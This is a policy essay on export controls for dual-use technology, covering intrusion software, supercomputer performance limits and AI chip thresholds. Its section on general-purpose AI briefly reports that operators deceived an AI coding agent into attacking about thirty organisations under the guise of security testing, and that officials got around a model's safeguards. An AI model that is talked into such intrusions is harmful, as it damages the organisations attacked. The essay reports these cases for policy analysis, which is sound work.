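This wording describes attackers' tools accurately, but defenders use the same tools. Companies hire penetration testers to break into their networks and find weak points. A researcher who discovers a flaw often writes a short program that exploits it, to prove the danger to the manufacturer. If the manufacturer is in another country, sending it the proof could count as exporting technology for intrusion software. Lawfare's *Wassenaar Export Controls on Surveillance Tools* recounts that security companies such as Symantec and FireEye said the definition even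 covered protective products that "hook" into a system to modify its code.

In May 2015 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) published a draft rule, *Wassenaar Arrangement 2013 Plenary Agreements Implementation*, in the Federal Register. BIS stated in the draft that the entries included penetration-testing products and proprietary research on vulnerabilities. The draft would have required a licence for every destination except Canada, with almost no exceptions. BIS would normally have refused a licence for items with "zero-day" capabilities, which exploit flaws unknown to the manufacturer, or "rootkit" capabilities, which hide an intruder's presence. It could also have asked applicants for parts of their source code.

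BIS received almost 300 comments. Bratus (2015), a security researcher at Dartmouth College, wrote that the language was overbroad and vague and that the bureau's FAQ had fixed neither problem. Many others warned that the control on technology could severely hinder legitimate research.

BIS later noted that a second entry in the same draft drew far fewer comments. It covered equipment for surveillance of internet traffic, but only if the equipment performed five functions together on a network the size of a national backbone. The equipment had to analyse the content of traffic, extract selected data, index the data, search it by personal details such as names, and map a person's relationships. The entry excluded equipment designed for marketing or for managing service quality. Requiring all five functions leaves out most innocent products, but a supplier can escape the control by removing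 one. BIS anticipated this and warned that sellers could not supply incomplete equipment if they knew that the buyer would add the missing part.

The government shelved the intrusion software rule and went back to its Wassenaar partners. In March 2016 the Commerce Secretary told industry groups that the United States had proposed to eliminate some of the controls, according to Steptoe's *Cybersecurity community beware*. Wassenaar kept them but changed the text in December 2017:

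- The entries for hardware and software now refer to "command and control" of intrusion software, which fits an attacker's operating platform better than a researcher's tools.
- The entry for technology excludes information that people exchange to disclose vulnerabilities or respond to cyber incidents.
- The entry for software excludes products that only provide basic updates and upgrades.

BIS put the revised entries into US law with *Information Security Controls* (2021), published in the Federal Register. The rule kept the 2013 definition of intrusion software and the licence requirement but added a broad exception that lets exporters ship these items to most destinations without a licence. The exception does not cover embargoed countries, and it restricts sales to governments and some private buyers in a longer list of countries. It also does not apply if the exporter "knows or has reason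 to know" that someone will use the item on a computer system without the owner's permission.

The owner's permission distinguishes a penetration test from a criminal intrusion, but it does not appear in the software's code. The negotiators could narrow the description of the software but could not include permission in it, so the American rule relies on what the exporter knows about the customer. The rule took effect in March 2022, more than eight years after Wassenaar adopted the entry.

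### Catch-all clauses and the evidence they need

A catch-all clause does not describe the items it controls. Nilsson's *"Catch All" Controls* (2000) is an official account of the American version. The United States introduced it for nuclear uses in the early 1980s and widened it after discovering that Iraq had used low-level dual-use goods to make chemical and biological weapons and missiles. When Nilsson wrote, more than 95 percent of US exports were on no control list. The United States was also shortening its lists after the Cold War, and officials wanted some protection against misuse of the goods no longer listed. The government processed about 175,000 individual licences in 1980 and fewer than 13,000 in 1999.

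Under the catch-all clause, exporters must apply for a licence if they know, or have reason to believe, that a buyer will use any item for weapons of mass destruction. The government publishes "red flags" to help them. Nilsson's example of a red flag is a small bakery that orders a high-performance computer.

Exporters complained that they did not know which buyers worried the government. Officials responded with a process for telling them, either by letter or by publishing the buyer's name. This gives companies a definite answer, but only about buyers the government has already identified, often with help from intelligence agencies.

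To punish a violation, enforcers have to show what the exporter knew. US law makes this easier by counting awareness of a "high probability" as knowledge. Bloomberg Law's *Export Controls 'Loopholes' Are a Risky Path for Trade Compliance* describes a $5.8 million settlement with an American company over unlisted goods. BIS relied on that standard and linked the goods to drone programmes. Officials still need e-mails, order histories or other evidence of what a company understood, and an exporter deceived by a front company may have broken no rule.

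The general purpose criterion also depends on intent, but its default is stricter. It treats a toxic chemical as a weapon unless the holder's purpose is permitted, while catch-all clauses allow an unlisted machine tool to be exported unless the exporter has reason to suspect the buyer. The stricter default is workable for nerve agents because they have so few legitimate users, but it would stop most trade in machine tools or software.

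### How the approaches compare

| Approach | Durability | Certainty for firms | What enforcers must prove |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose: chemical weapons | High; it covered agents that no list named | Good for listed chemicals, weaker for the rest | An impermissible purpose, or types and quantities that fit no permitted one |
| Technical parameter: key length | Low; the main limit changed three times between 1996 and 2000 | High; the product's specification gives the answer | The length of the key |
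| Description of function: intrusion software | Moderate; the definition lasted, but the controls around it needed exclusions | Low at first, better after 2017 | How the product works and, under the US exception, what the exporter had reason to know |
| Catch-all clause | High; it names no item that could become outdated | Low, unless the government has named the buyer | The end use or user, and the exporter's knowledge of it |

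Controls based on purpose last longest because purpose does not change with technology, but they are the hardest to enforce because purpose leaves little trace in the object. The chemical treaty comes closest to being both durable and enforceable, since it uses a purpose test for the prohibition and lists for routine inspection. An outdated list therefore weakens inspection but does not make a new poison legal. The key-length rules had no purpose test to fall back on, so the special controls on encryption mostly stopped applying to a product once it fell below the limit.

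### What carries over to general-purpose AI

The developer of an open-weight AI model publishes its weights, the numbers produced by training, so that anyone can download and run it. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) argues that these files are more like encryption than centrifuges because people can copy them instantly, and predicts that restrictions on them will fail as the limits on encryption did in the 1990s. It proposes shifting more of the control to hardware, which officials can physically check, alongside safety evaluations before release and other safeguards.

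*The LLM Mirage* (2026) argues almost the opposite, that governments should regulate AI systems by their intended use and foreseeable effects, as the law of war does with weapons. It says that rules based on computing hardware burden harmless systems and miss weaponised ones. Regulating by intended use suits an army reviewing a weapon it plans to buy, because the army knows what the weapon is for. But the developer of a general-purpose model has millions of users and cannot know in advance what each one intends.

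The chemical treaty suggests that the two ideas can work together, since it uses a purpose test for the prohibition and physical checks for inspection. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) compares the precursor chemicals and factories that the OPCW monitors with AI infrastructure, because both have peaceful uses and can contribute to catastrophic harm. Inspectors can count chips much as they weigh chemicals, but they cannot apply the test of types and quantities to a model, because a single copy of its weights can serve a hospital and a criminal equally well. *Governing dual-use technologies* (2024) describes how the OPCW also oversees the destruction of stockpiles, but no inspector could confirm that every copy of a downloaded model had been deleted.

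The wording of the intrusion software entry fits general-purpose AI models badly. It covers software "specially designed" for certain tasks, but a general-purpose model may be able to write exploits without anyone having designed it specially for that. The problem of permission also remains. In 2025 a group that Anthropic linked to the Chinese state used the company's coding agent to attack about thirty organisations. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) reports that the operators deceived the model into treating the work as defensive security testing.

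Anthropic nevertheless detected the campaign. A company that runs a model on its own servers can see how customers use it, while the seller of a machine tool usually can't see what buyers do with the tool. A "reason to know" standard could therefore work better for hosted models than for most exports. The standard would achieve little for open weights, because their developer may never learn who downloaded them. US export rules also generally exempt published software.

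BIS has already extended the catch-all approach to AI chips. Its *Policy Statement on Controls that May Apply to Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) warns that exporters may need a licence to supply chips for training a model on behalf of a company headquartered in China or certain other countries. The requirement applies if exporters know the model will support weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence, and they must not deliberately avoid finding out. But a buyer can train a model for customer service and find a military use for it later, so there may be no military purpose for the exporter to discover when the chips are shipped.

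In June 2026 the US government instead restricted two models by name. A letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered Anthropic to deny all foreign nationals, wherever they were, access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, according to PYMNTS's *Commerce Department Threatened Anthropic With Criminal Charges Over AI Models* (2026). Officials had reportedly found ways around the models' safeguards (Chow, *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic's newest AI models over security risks*, 2026). The order was clear about which products it covered, but Anthropic could not quickly separate foreign users from American ones, so on 12 June it shut the models off for everyone. The department lifted the restrictions on 30 June after a review (Miller, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, 2026).

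A list of names does not cover a rival model with similar abilities. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, an open-weight model, and British and American government testers ran it against a simulated corporate network. Woodward and Rogoyski report that Kimi K3 completed the 32-step attack once in ten attempts, while the strongest closed models, with their system-level safeguards off, succeeded six or seven times in ten. Anyone whom Washington had cut off from the best American models that month would have had to accept a weaker one, whereas foreign buyers of encryption in the 1990s could get an equally strong product elsewhere.

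## Setting a numerical line: export limits on fast computers

A 56-bit key has as many bits now as it did in 1998, but what counts as a fast computer changes with every new product. From 1991 the United States and its partners rated computers with a formula and restricted exports of those above a certain rating. They wanted to deny potential adversaries the computing power to design nuclear weapons and missiles, break codes and track submarines. Over the next fifteen years they raised the limits repeatedly, and in 2006 they abandoned the formula.

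### From a list of names to a number

In 1984 the United States and Japan, the two main makers of supercomputers, agreed to coordinate exports. *Building on the Basics* (Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart, 1995), a Stanford study for the Commerce and Defense departments, recounts that for seven years they controlled the ten or so fastest machines by name. A new machine came under control if it exceeded 100 million floating-point operations per second. But the governments never published the terms, and manufacturers came to feel that licensing decisions were arbitrary.

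In 1991 the two governments replaced the names with a number, defining a "supercomputer" as any computer rated at 195 MTOPS or more. Buyers in many countries had to accept safeguards such as round-the-clock surveillance or audits of the machine's activity. Within two years, some desktop workstations met the definition. When President Clinton visited Silicon Graphics in early 1993, an employee asked him to lift the limit because the company's workstations now exceeded it. An appendix to the National Academies' *Finding Common Ground* (1991) had already called static thresholds for supercomputers obsolete and suggested indexing them.

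A government committee on trade promotion proposed 2,000 MTOPS in September 1993, but Japan would accept only 1,500. The Commerce Department adopted Japan's figure in February 1994 in a rule, the Bureau of Export Administration's *Computers* (1994).

### How the rating worked

MTOPS, or millions of theoretical operations per second, is the unit of composite theoretical performance (CTP). CoCom, the Western allies' export control body during the Cold War, adopted the CTP rating in 1990. The 1994 rule gives the calculation in three steps.

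1. Find the rate R at which each processing element can work, in millions of operations per second, from the shortest execution times that the manufacturer certifies.
2. Multiply R by a factor for word length, L = 1/3 + WL/96, where WL is the number of bits in each operand. The factor is 1 for 64-bit operations and 2/3 for 32-bit operations. The product is the element's theoretical performance, TP.
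3. Add the elements together, fastest first, at a discount: CTP = TP₁ + C₂·TP₂ + … + Cₙ·TPₙ. If the elements have separate memories and fast links, C is 0.75 for the 2nd to the 32nd element, 0.60 up to the 64th, 0.45 up to the 256th and 0.30 after that.

A processor that performs 300 million 64-bit operations per second rates 300 MTOPS on its own. Sixteen of them in one machine rate 300 + 15 × 0.75 × 300, or 3,675 MTOPS. The formula discounts the added processors because processors lose time passing data to one another. Sixty-four rate 13,035 MTOPS, since the discount is steeper in the larger machine.

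CoCom's members wanted a rating that exporters could work out from technical specifications without running a program, because test results also depend on the quality of the software. (The rating that US rules now use for AI chips, total processing performance, likewise combines speed with bit length.) But CoCom's rating ignored memory size, the speed of data exchange with other devices, and whether a machine could survive vibration in an aircraft. It also ignored ordinary networks, so sixteen of the same processors in separate workstations on an office network still counted as sixteen machines of 300 MTOPS each. Together, they could do much of the work of a supercomputer on problems that split into independent pieces.

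### The Stanford study's two bounds

In early 1995 the Clinton administration began another review, and the Stanford study was meant to give it a method for choosing the limit. Goodman and colleagues argued that the controls made sense only if three premises held:

- some problems of great importance to national security need high-performance computers;
- some countries of concern have the scientific and military means to work on those problems;
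- the computers have features that make it possible to control them.

The control has no purpose unless some problem requires such a machine and an adversary could use the results, and it has no effect unless the machines can be controlled. The authors left the judgment about adversaries mainly to the intelligence community and turned the other two premises into numbers.

The lower bound is the rating of the most powerful computer that governments can no longer control. To find it, the study considered each model's size, price and age, the number sold, the role of dealers, and how easily an owner could upgrade it. The multiprocessor servers of Silicon Graphics came out near the top. Several thousand were in use, many sold through a large network of third parties. In March 1994 a two-processor model cost $128,000 and the full 18-processor version $1.2 million. A buyer could get the small one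 without triggering the controls on supercomputers and add processor boards later, and the manufacturer might never know. The study assumed that a model became uncontrollable about two years after its first shipment, when a second-hand market had developed. The machines that Russia, China and India built for themselves did not raise the bound, because they had fallen behind the Western servers.

The upper bound is the computing power needed by the least demanding important military application above the lower bound. If officials set the limit any higher, they allow exports of the machines that this application needs. The paper reports one cluster of applications starting at about 7,000 MTOPS, including developing acoustic sensors and processing radar images. Another started at about 10,000 MTOPS and included military weather forecasting and simulating nuclear blasts.

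| Date | Lower bound (MTOPS) | Applications from 7,000 | Applications from 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-1995 | About 4,200, within a range of 4,000 to 5,000 | Deniable | Deniable |
| 1996 (forecast) | 4,800 | Deniable | Deniable |
| 1997 (forecast) | 7,600 | Largely lost | Deniable |
| Before 2000 (forecast) | Over 16,000 | Lost | Lost |

In mid-1995, officials could set an enforceable limit between about 4,200 and 7,000 MTOPS and keep both clusters under control. According to the forecasts, that range would disappear in late 1996 or 1997. After that, any enforceable limit would release most of the first cluster. If the lower bound rose steadily between the last two forecasts, it would pass 10,000 MTOPS in about 1998.

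Some applications needed much faster computers. Real-time processing for a new type of towed sonar, for instance, would need at least 120,000 MTOPS, and the authors expected more such uses to appear. But they conjectured that most military applications were already possible on computers whose export could not be controlled, or would be by 2000. These included the applications that had originally motivated the policy. A country could design a basic nuclear weapon with widely available computers and do a good deal of codebreaking on clusters of workstations.

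Both bounds were less certain than they looked. The authors had about three months for the analysis. For the upper bound, they asked American engineers for the smallest computer that would do the job, but these engineers always wanted faster machines and weren't used to thinking about the minimum. A foreign team with worse hardware might also have written more efficient software. The lower bound depended heavily on the two-year lag. If a server became uncontrollable after one year, which the authors thought possible for some models, the gap would close about a year sooner. They recommended repeating the analysis at least once a year.

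### The limit for civilian buyers in Tier 3

*Building on the Basics* became much of the basis for a policy that President Clinton announced in October 1995. Under the rules of January 1996, the Commerce Department sorted countries into four tiers. Tier 1 was for close allies and Tier 2 for countries of little concern. Tier 3 was for countries that posed a possible risk of proliferation or diversion, including China, Russia, India, Pakistan and Israel. Tier 4 was for states that the US government accused of supporting terrorism.

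Under the Tier 3 rules, military buyers needed a licence for any computer above 2,000 MTOPS, while civilian buyers needed one only above 7,000. The civilian threshold fits the Stanford analysis well, since it was above the forecast lower bound for 1996 and just at the edge of the first cluster of applications.

The table tracks that civilian limit. Its sources are the Bureau of Export Administration's *Revision of High Performance Computer Licensing Policy* (1999), a later rule from the same bureau (2000), and, for the other steps, McLoughlin and Fergusson's history, *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (2006).

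| Date | Limit (MTOPS) | Reason given |
|---|---|---|
| January 1996 | 7,000 | Rapid technical advances, weighed against security and proliferation concerns |
| August 1999 | 12,300 | Rapid evolution of computer technology |
| February 2000 (announced) | 20,000 | Availability from foreign suppliers, the general rationale for increases in this period |
| October 2000 | 28,000 | Wide commercial availability of machines up to this level |
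| January 2001 | 85,000 | Lack of a meaningful standard for controlling computers |
| March 2002 | 190,000 | Reportedly, the arrival of Intel's Itanium chip; a popular server with 32 of them had this rating |

The limit rose 27-fold in about six years, doubling about every 15 months on average. It did not change for the first three and a half years, despite the advice to review it annually. *High-Performance Computing, National Security Applications, and Export Control Policy* (1998), a follow-up by Goodman, Wolcott and Patrick Homer, then supplied much of the basis for the 1999 changes, and the administration promised a review every six months. Five increases followed in less than three years. One tripled the limit about three months after the previous increase.

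The officials' own estimates of what they could control changed just as abruptly. In August 1999 the Bureau of Export Administration judged that computers of up to 6,500 MTOPS were uncontrollable. Fourteen months later it called 28,000 MTOPS, more than four times as high, a "realistic and enforceable control level". Ordinary computers had not become four times faster in that time. The estimate rose partly because officials changed their minds about eight-processor machines. They had treated these as harder to obtain or assemble than four-processor ones, but by October 2000 they had decided this was no longer true, because boards, chipsets and operating systems were available all over the world. For the same reason they stopped distinguishing between civilian and military buyers, so the last three limits in the table applied to both.

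### The notice periods of 1997

The 1996 rules let exporters ship computers below the limit to civilian buyers without a government licence. Some machines ended up elsewhere. McLoughlin and Fergusson write that Russia reportedly obtained 16 IBM computers for a nuclear weapons laboratory by evading the licence requirements, and that a Hong Kong distributor allegedly sold a Sun Microsystems machine that turned up at a Chinese military research institute. The Russians eventually moved their computers to a commercial centre, and the Sun machine went back to the United States in November 1997.

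That same month Congress tightened the rules for Tier 3 in the National Defense Authorization Act for 1998. An exporter now had to give notice before shipping any computer above 2,000 MTOPS. If the Secretary of Commerce, Defense, State or Energy objected within ten days, the exporter needed a licence. The Commerce Department also had to check on these computers after delivery. To raise the 2,000 figure, the president had to send Congress a report on foreign availability, the military uses of computers up to the new level and the effect on national security. The new figure took effect 180 days after the report, while moving a country out of Tier 3 took 120 days.

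The Act thus created a second threshold, the notice level, which rose later than the licence limit. The licence limit for civilian buyers went up to 12,300 MTOPS in August 1999, but the notice level stayed at 2,000 until 23 January 2000. In the meantime a company could sell a 10,000 MTOPS machine to a Chinese bank without a licence, provided it told the government first and nobody objected. In October 2000 the Bureau of Export Administration scheduled a notice level of 28,000 for the following February, by which time the licence limit was already 85,000.

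Congress later cut the wait for a new level from 180 days to 60. At the pace the licence limit rose between 1996 and 2002, a level that was right on the day of the report would have been about 23 percent too low after 180 days and about 8 percent too low after 60.

The delivery checks had a similar problem. In January 2002 a Commerce official testified that about 700 inspections were backlogged, some of them for computers no longer fast enough to be controlled. Inspectors had to work through these while, the official said, Chinese authorities were denying them access to advanced machines with potential military uses.

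### Updating or retreat

Much of the increase only kept the limit in step with ordinary computers. McLoughlin and Fergusson note that by 2004 most new desktop computers rated between 6,000 and 12,000 MTOPS. If the limit had stayed at 7,000, American companies would have needed a licence to sell many standard office PCs in Moscow or Delhi. No government could have tracked those machines, and nobody had meant to control them when the policy began.

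Commercial pressure is also evident. The first big increase in the threshold that defined a supercomputer originated in a trade promotion report. The March 2002 limit equalled the rating of a server that companies wanted to sell. Manufacturers argued that lost sales would leave them less money for research and hurt the armed forces, which increasingly bought commercial technology. Senator Jon Kyl replied that the United States should not arm nations that threaten its security. The sums at stake in China were fairly small. In 2004, with the limit at 190,000 MTOPS, American companies sold China $780 million worth of computers and components, about 3 percent of their exports of such goods.

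The most thorough criticism came from Congress's audit office, the General Accounting Office (GAO, now the Government Accountability Office), which examined the Clinton administration's justification for the increases. According to McLoughlin and Fergusson's summary, GAO found that the administration had not said which security interests it was protecting at each performance level or determined which military applications it needed to control. The administration had based its decisions on whether computers were available, and neither law nor regulation defined "widely available" or "controllable".

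Part of this has a good answer. If a country can buy a machine through a dealer anyway, a licence requirement does not deny it the machine, however dangerous the application. The Stanford method starts from availability for that reason, and Goodman and colleagues warned that trying to control the uncontrollable would damage the credibility of the whole system. But this answer covers only the lower bound, and above it officials still have to know what they are giving up. Five years before GAO, the Stanford authors had made much the same complaint, that the policy had run for many years without a rigorous evaluation of the applications behind it. They recommended listing the applications, removing each one when a country could run it cost-effectively on uncontrollable machines, and putting some of the burden of proof on those who wanted looser controls.

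Without such a list, it is hard to tell whether the later increases maintained the controls or retreated from them. A computer's rating alone is a poor guide to its danger, since engineers designed the F-22, then the most advanced American fighter, with a Cray rated at only 958 MTOPS. The increases up to 28,000 are roughly in line with the Stanford forecast that the lower bound would pass 16,000 before 2000. The jump to 85,000 looks more like a retreat, because when President Clinton made it, he said he favoured ending the controls and was keeping them because the 1997 Act required it. In May 2003 the House of Representatives voted 217 to 207 against repealing those requirements.

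### A new formula in 2006

By 2001, GAO, the Defense Science Board (which advises the Pentagon) and the Center for Strategic and International Studies (a think tank) had all recommended abandoning MTOPS. The center thought no single parameter could measure a system's performance. The Wassenaar Arrangement instead adopted a different formula in December 2005, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (2006) put it into US law the following April.

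The bureau objected to CTP mainly because it gave similar ratings to machines of very different military value. A vector computer applies one instruction to a series of numbers and is very efficient at some scientific problems. Only a few companies made such machines, usually to order, so governments could still control them. Anyone could assemble a cluster of mass-market processors with the same CTP, although it was less useful for those problems.

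Counting short operations made the distortion worse, because chipmakers had added circuits for sound and video that perform several of them at once. If a processor can do two 32-bit operations in the time of one 64-bit operation, the 1994 formula doubles its rate and then multiplies it by 2/3. This raises its rating by a third, even though its capacity for 64-bit scientific work has not changed. The bureau estimated that, overall, counting such operations overstated the scientific capability of mass-market machines by as much as a factor of two.

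The new measure, adjusted peak performance (APP), counts only floating-point additions and multiplications of 64 bits or more. For each processor one takes the peak rate R in trillions of such operations per second (teraflops), multiplies it by a weight W, and adds up the results:

APP = W₁·R₁ + W₂·R₂ + … + Wₙ·Rₙ

The weight is 0.9 for a vector processor and 0.3 for any other. Weighted speed is measured in weighted teraflops (WT), and the control level was 0.75 WT. A vector machine therefore reached the limit at a peak speed of about 0.83 teraflops, while a cluster of ordinary processors reached it at 2.5 teraflops, three times as high.

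The weights built an approximate judgment about military usefulness into the calculation, something CTP had deliberately avoided. The bureau described 0.3 as a rough reflection of how the two types of machine compared over a range of applications, and acknowledged that efficiency varied widely. The 1995 Stanford study had suggested a fuller profile that also covered memory, the links between processors, physical size and reliability. The bureau had considered formulas that included memory and link speed, but found that the alternatives raised problems of definition or required manufacturers to disclose more confidential data. It settled for a measure that exporters could calculate from industry-standard figures.

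The new limit still depended heavily on the lower bound. Officials considered benchmarks and what the Defense and Energy departments used, but also what Tier 3 countries could already build, including Chinese clusters of commodity processors on the list of the world's 500 fastest computers. For computer software and technology, Wassenaar set the basic level at 0.04 WT because chipmakers projected that a processor in production by the end of 2007 would rate 0.0384.

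Other numbers in the regulations had received no such attention. One entry, which supported controls on states accused of terrorism, covered computers starting at 6 MTOPS, about the performance of an Intel 386, a processor from the 1980s. To convert old limits, officials found a chip with the same CTP, calculated its APP and rounded up. The threshold for this entry became 0.00001 WT, which still covered practically every computer on sale.

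A provision on processing licence applications had gone out of date in the opposite direction. It exempted controlled computers of up to 500 MTOPS from a special review, at a time when national security controls started at 260. In 1998 the starting point rose to 2,000, so the exemption no longer covered any computers. The Bureau of Industry and Security admitted in 2006 that officials had "repeatedly overlooked" the exemption's limit when they raised the main level.

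## Products built to fit under the line: AI chips since 2022

The computer limits of the 1990s went out of date mainly because ordinary machines got faster. American limits on AI chips have had an additional problem since 2022. Nvidia, which dominates the market, has designed chips for China that fall just under the limits.

Several properties of a chip matter for AI, and a designer who has to reduce one can keep or improve the others. Processing speed is the number of arithmetic operations a chip performs per second. Interconnect bandwidth is the rate at which it exchanges data with other chips, which matters for training because developers spread a large model over thousands of chips. Memory bandwidth is the rate at which a chip reads its own memory. It often limits how fast a finished model can produce text, because the chip has to keep rereading the model's weights.

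The table uses the manufacturers' published specifications. TPP, or total processing performance, is speed multiplied by the bit length of each operation.

| Chip | TPP | Interconnect (GB/s) | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | Place in the rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia A100 | 4,992 | 600 | About 2,000 | Just over the 2022 limits |
| Nvidia A800 | 4,992 | 400 | About 2,000 | Built to fit under the 2022 limits |
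| Nvidia H100 | 15,832 | 900 | 3,350 | Over the 2022 limits |
| Nvidia H800 | 15,832 | 400 | 3,350 | Built to fit under the 2022 limits |
| Nvidia H20 | 2,368 | 900 | 4,000 | Built to fit under the 2023 limits |
| Nvidia H200 | 15,832 | 900 | 4,800 | Named in the January 2026 rule |
| AMD MI325X | About 20,900 | About 900 | 6,000 | Named in the January 2026 rule |
| Nvidia B200 | About 36,000 | 1,800 | About 8,000 | Over the January 2026 limits |

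### October 2022: speed and interconnect together

On 7 October 2022 BIS began to require licences for sending advanced AI chips to China. The rule covered a chip if its speed in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the bit length, was at least 4,800 and it could also exchange data with other chips at 600 GB/s or more. The A100, then the standard chip for training, was 4 percent over the speed threshold and exactly at the interconnect threshold.

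A chip had to meet both conditions to be covered, so lowering either figure was enough to exempt it. A month later, Nvidia announced the A800, an A100 with its interconnect speed cut to 400 GB/s. The H800, a similar version of the newer H100, kept a processing speed more than three times the limit.

Customers could make up for some of the lost bandwidth with software. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s in 2024. Its engineers set aside 20 of the 132 processing blocks on each chip to manage communication, which reduced the chips' computing speed somewhat but let them train a model that competed with the best American ones.

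### October 2023: TPP and performance density

BIS revised the limits a year later in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). It wanted to close loopholes in the 2022 rule, as Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips* (2023) recounts. The new rule dropped the interconnect condition, so high speed alone was enough to bring a chip under control. It also gave the speed rating a name and a fuller definition:

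TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the chip's peak rate of multiply-accumulate steps, in trillions per second. Each step is a multiplication followed by an addition, so the formula includes a factor of 2. Manufacturers usually count both operations in the speeds they publish, so TPP is the published figure multiplied by the bit length. The H200 performs 989.5 trillion 16-bit operations per second, and 989.5 × 16 gives a TPP of about 15,832.

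The H200 runs twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit numbers, but its rating stays the same because the bit length is halved. The old CTP formula would have given it a higher rating at 8 bits, and APP would not have counted operations on such short numbers, even though they make up most AI computation.

Under the 2023 rule, any chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more needed a licence, which ended sales of the A800 and H800. But a limit on each chip's performance can lead manufacturers to make smaller chips and customers to buy more of them. BIS therefore added performance density, which is TPP divided by the area, in square millimetres, of the silicon made with an advanced process.

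Suppose Nvidia had split the A100 design into three equal chips. The A100 has a TPP of 4,992 and an area of 826 square millimetres, so its density is about 6.0. Each smaller chip would have the same density and a TPP of 1,664. The rule would have covered all three, because it applied to chips with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 5.92. A lower tier covered less dense chips with a TPP of at least 2,400 and a density of at least 1.6, or a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 3.2. Exporters could ship some chips in this tier after notifying the government.

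Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, fell just short of the lower tier as well. It used the H100's large piece of silicon, about 814 square millimetres, with much of the computing circuitry disabled. Its TPP of 2,368 was 1.3 percent below the limit of 2,400. Its density was 2.9, below the alternative limit of 3.2, partly because the area of the disabled circuits still counted.

BIS had stopped limiting interconnect bandwidth, so the H20 had the full 900 GB/s, which Nvidia had cut for the H800. Nvidia also gave the H20 19 percent more memory bandwidth than the H100 and 15 percent of its computing speed, so the chip was slow for training but very good at running trained models.

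A threshold is supposed to make companies sell weaker products, so a product that fits under it defeats the rule only if it still has the ability the rule was meant to deny. The A800 and H800 kept nearly all of that ability. The H20 gave up most of its training speed, so on that count the 2023 rule worked. From late 2024, AI companies began to release "reasoning" models, which write out long chains of thought before they answer. Running models then took much more computing power, so the H20 became more valuable to Chinese companies although the chip had not changed.

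In December 2024 BIS issued further restrictions, including a control on high-bandwidth memory (the fast memory used in AI chips) sold as a separate component (Cleary Gottlieb, *BIS Further Restricts Exports of Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Chips to China*, 2025). A Chinese buyer could still get such memory by buying an H20.

### The H20 licence decisions of 2025

In December 2023 Gina Raimondo, then Commerce Secretary, warned chipmakers against redesigning products around a cut-off. If a new chip still let China do advanced AI, she said, "I'm going to control it the very next day." The government took about sixteen months to control the H20, while Nvidia had needed about a month to announce the A800.

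In April 2025 the Trump administration told Nvidia by letter that it needed a licence to send China the H20, or any other chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth or a combination of the two. According to Nvidia, officials cited the risk that the chips would end up in a Chinese supercomputer. The company took a $4.5 billion charge for inventory and supplier orders it could no longer use. The H20 still complied with the published limits, which BIS had not changed.

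Three months later the administration reversed itself. Nvidia announced in July that officials had assured it that they would grant licences, and in August President Trump said the government would receive 15 percent of the revenue from the sales. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick argued that the H20 was only Nvidia's fourth-best chip and that selling it would keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology. The Chinese authorities then discouraged companies from buying the H20.

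The H20's specifications did not change between April and July, so no technical argument about where to put the threshold can explain both decisions. Officials had changed their minds about whether selling China such a chip was more dangerous than leaving the market to Chinese manufacturers.

### January 2026: limits that fit two products

In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China the H200, a much stronger chip. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) published the details in January in its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). Exporters still need a licence, but BIS now reviews each application on its merits, instead of presuming it will refuse, if the chip's TPP is below 21,000 and its total memory bandwidth is below 6,500 GB/s.

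The rule lists the H200 and AMD's MI325X as examples of qualifying chips. The MI325X has a TPP of about 20,900, less than half a percent under the limit, and a memory bandwidth of 6,000 GB/s. Nvidia's B200 is well over both limits. BIS did not explain in the rule how it chose either limit, and the obvious reading is that officials picked the products first and then set the limits above them. The H200's TPP is more than three times the 4,800 at which licensing starts, and nearly seven times that of the H20, which the government had blocked nine months earlier.

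In other respects BIS had learned from the previous rounds:

- It limited memory bandwidth, which Nvidia had been free to raise in the H20. Its definition includes memory outside the chip's package, so moving the memory elsewhere on the circuit board does not help.
- A chip must already have been on sale in the United States when the rule came out. Exports to China may not exceed half the computing power that American customers have bought in the same product, so a model made only for China would have a quota of zero.
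- An independent American laboratory must test samples from every shipment, and the exporter has to explain any change in the specifications since launch.

These conditions make it hard to design a new chip to fit under the line, but they don't show that the line is in the right place. The Bureau of Industry and Security justified the change by citing the national security benefits of American leadership in AI, and said the conditions would keep China's computing capabilities from exceeding those of the United States. According to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*, Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, said that controls "should evolve with changes in technology", and President Trump spoke of American jobs and taxpayers. The government also had a financial interest. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy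 for Advanced AI Chips Destined for China* (2026) notes that the government simultaneously raised tariffs on semiconductors with the same performance thresholds.

Critics focused on quantity. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, considered exports of 850,000 H200s. According to Introl's *BIS Reverses Course* (2026), it found that China's own factories would make the equivalent of only about 390,000 in 2026, so the exports would roughly triple the country's supply and be enough to train models as good as the best American ones. If these figures are right, China could make some chips of this class but far fewer than it wanted, so officials cannot defend the new limit as their predecessors did in the 1990s, by arguing that buyers could get the machines anyway.

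According to *US gov't allows Chinese telecom giant ZTE to purchase Nvidia H200* (Ferreira, 2026), by July the US government had cleared the telecoms company ZTE to buy H200s, having already cleared Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, but the Chinese government still had the final say on purchases.

### Renting what one may not buy

A company that cannot import a chip may be able to rent one in another country. BIS decided in 2009, and confirmed in 2014, that supplying computing power over a network was not an export, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). This position, which dates from before AI chips were an export control issue, meant that a limit on a chip's performance applied to shipping the chip but not to using it remotely.

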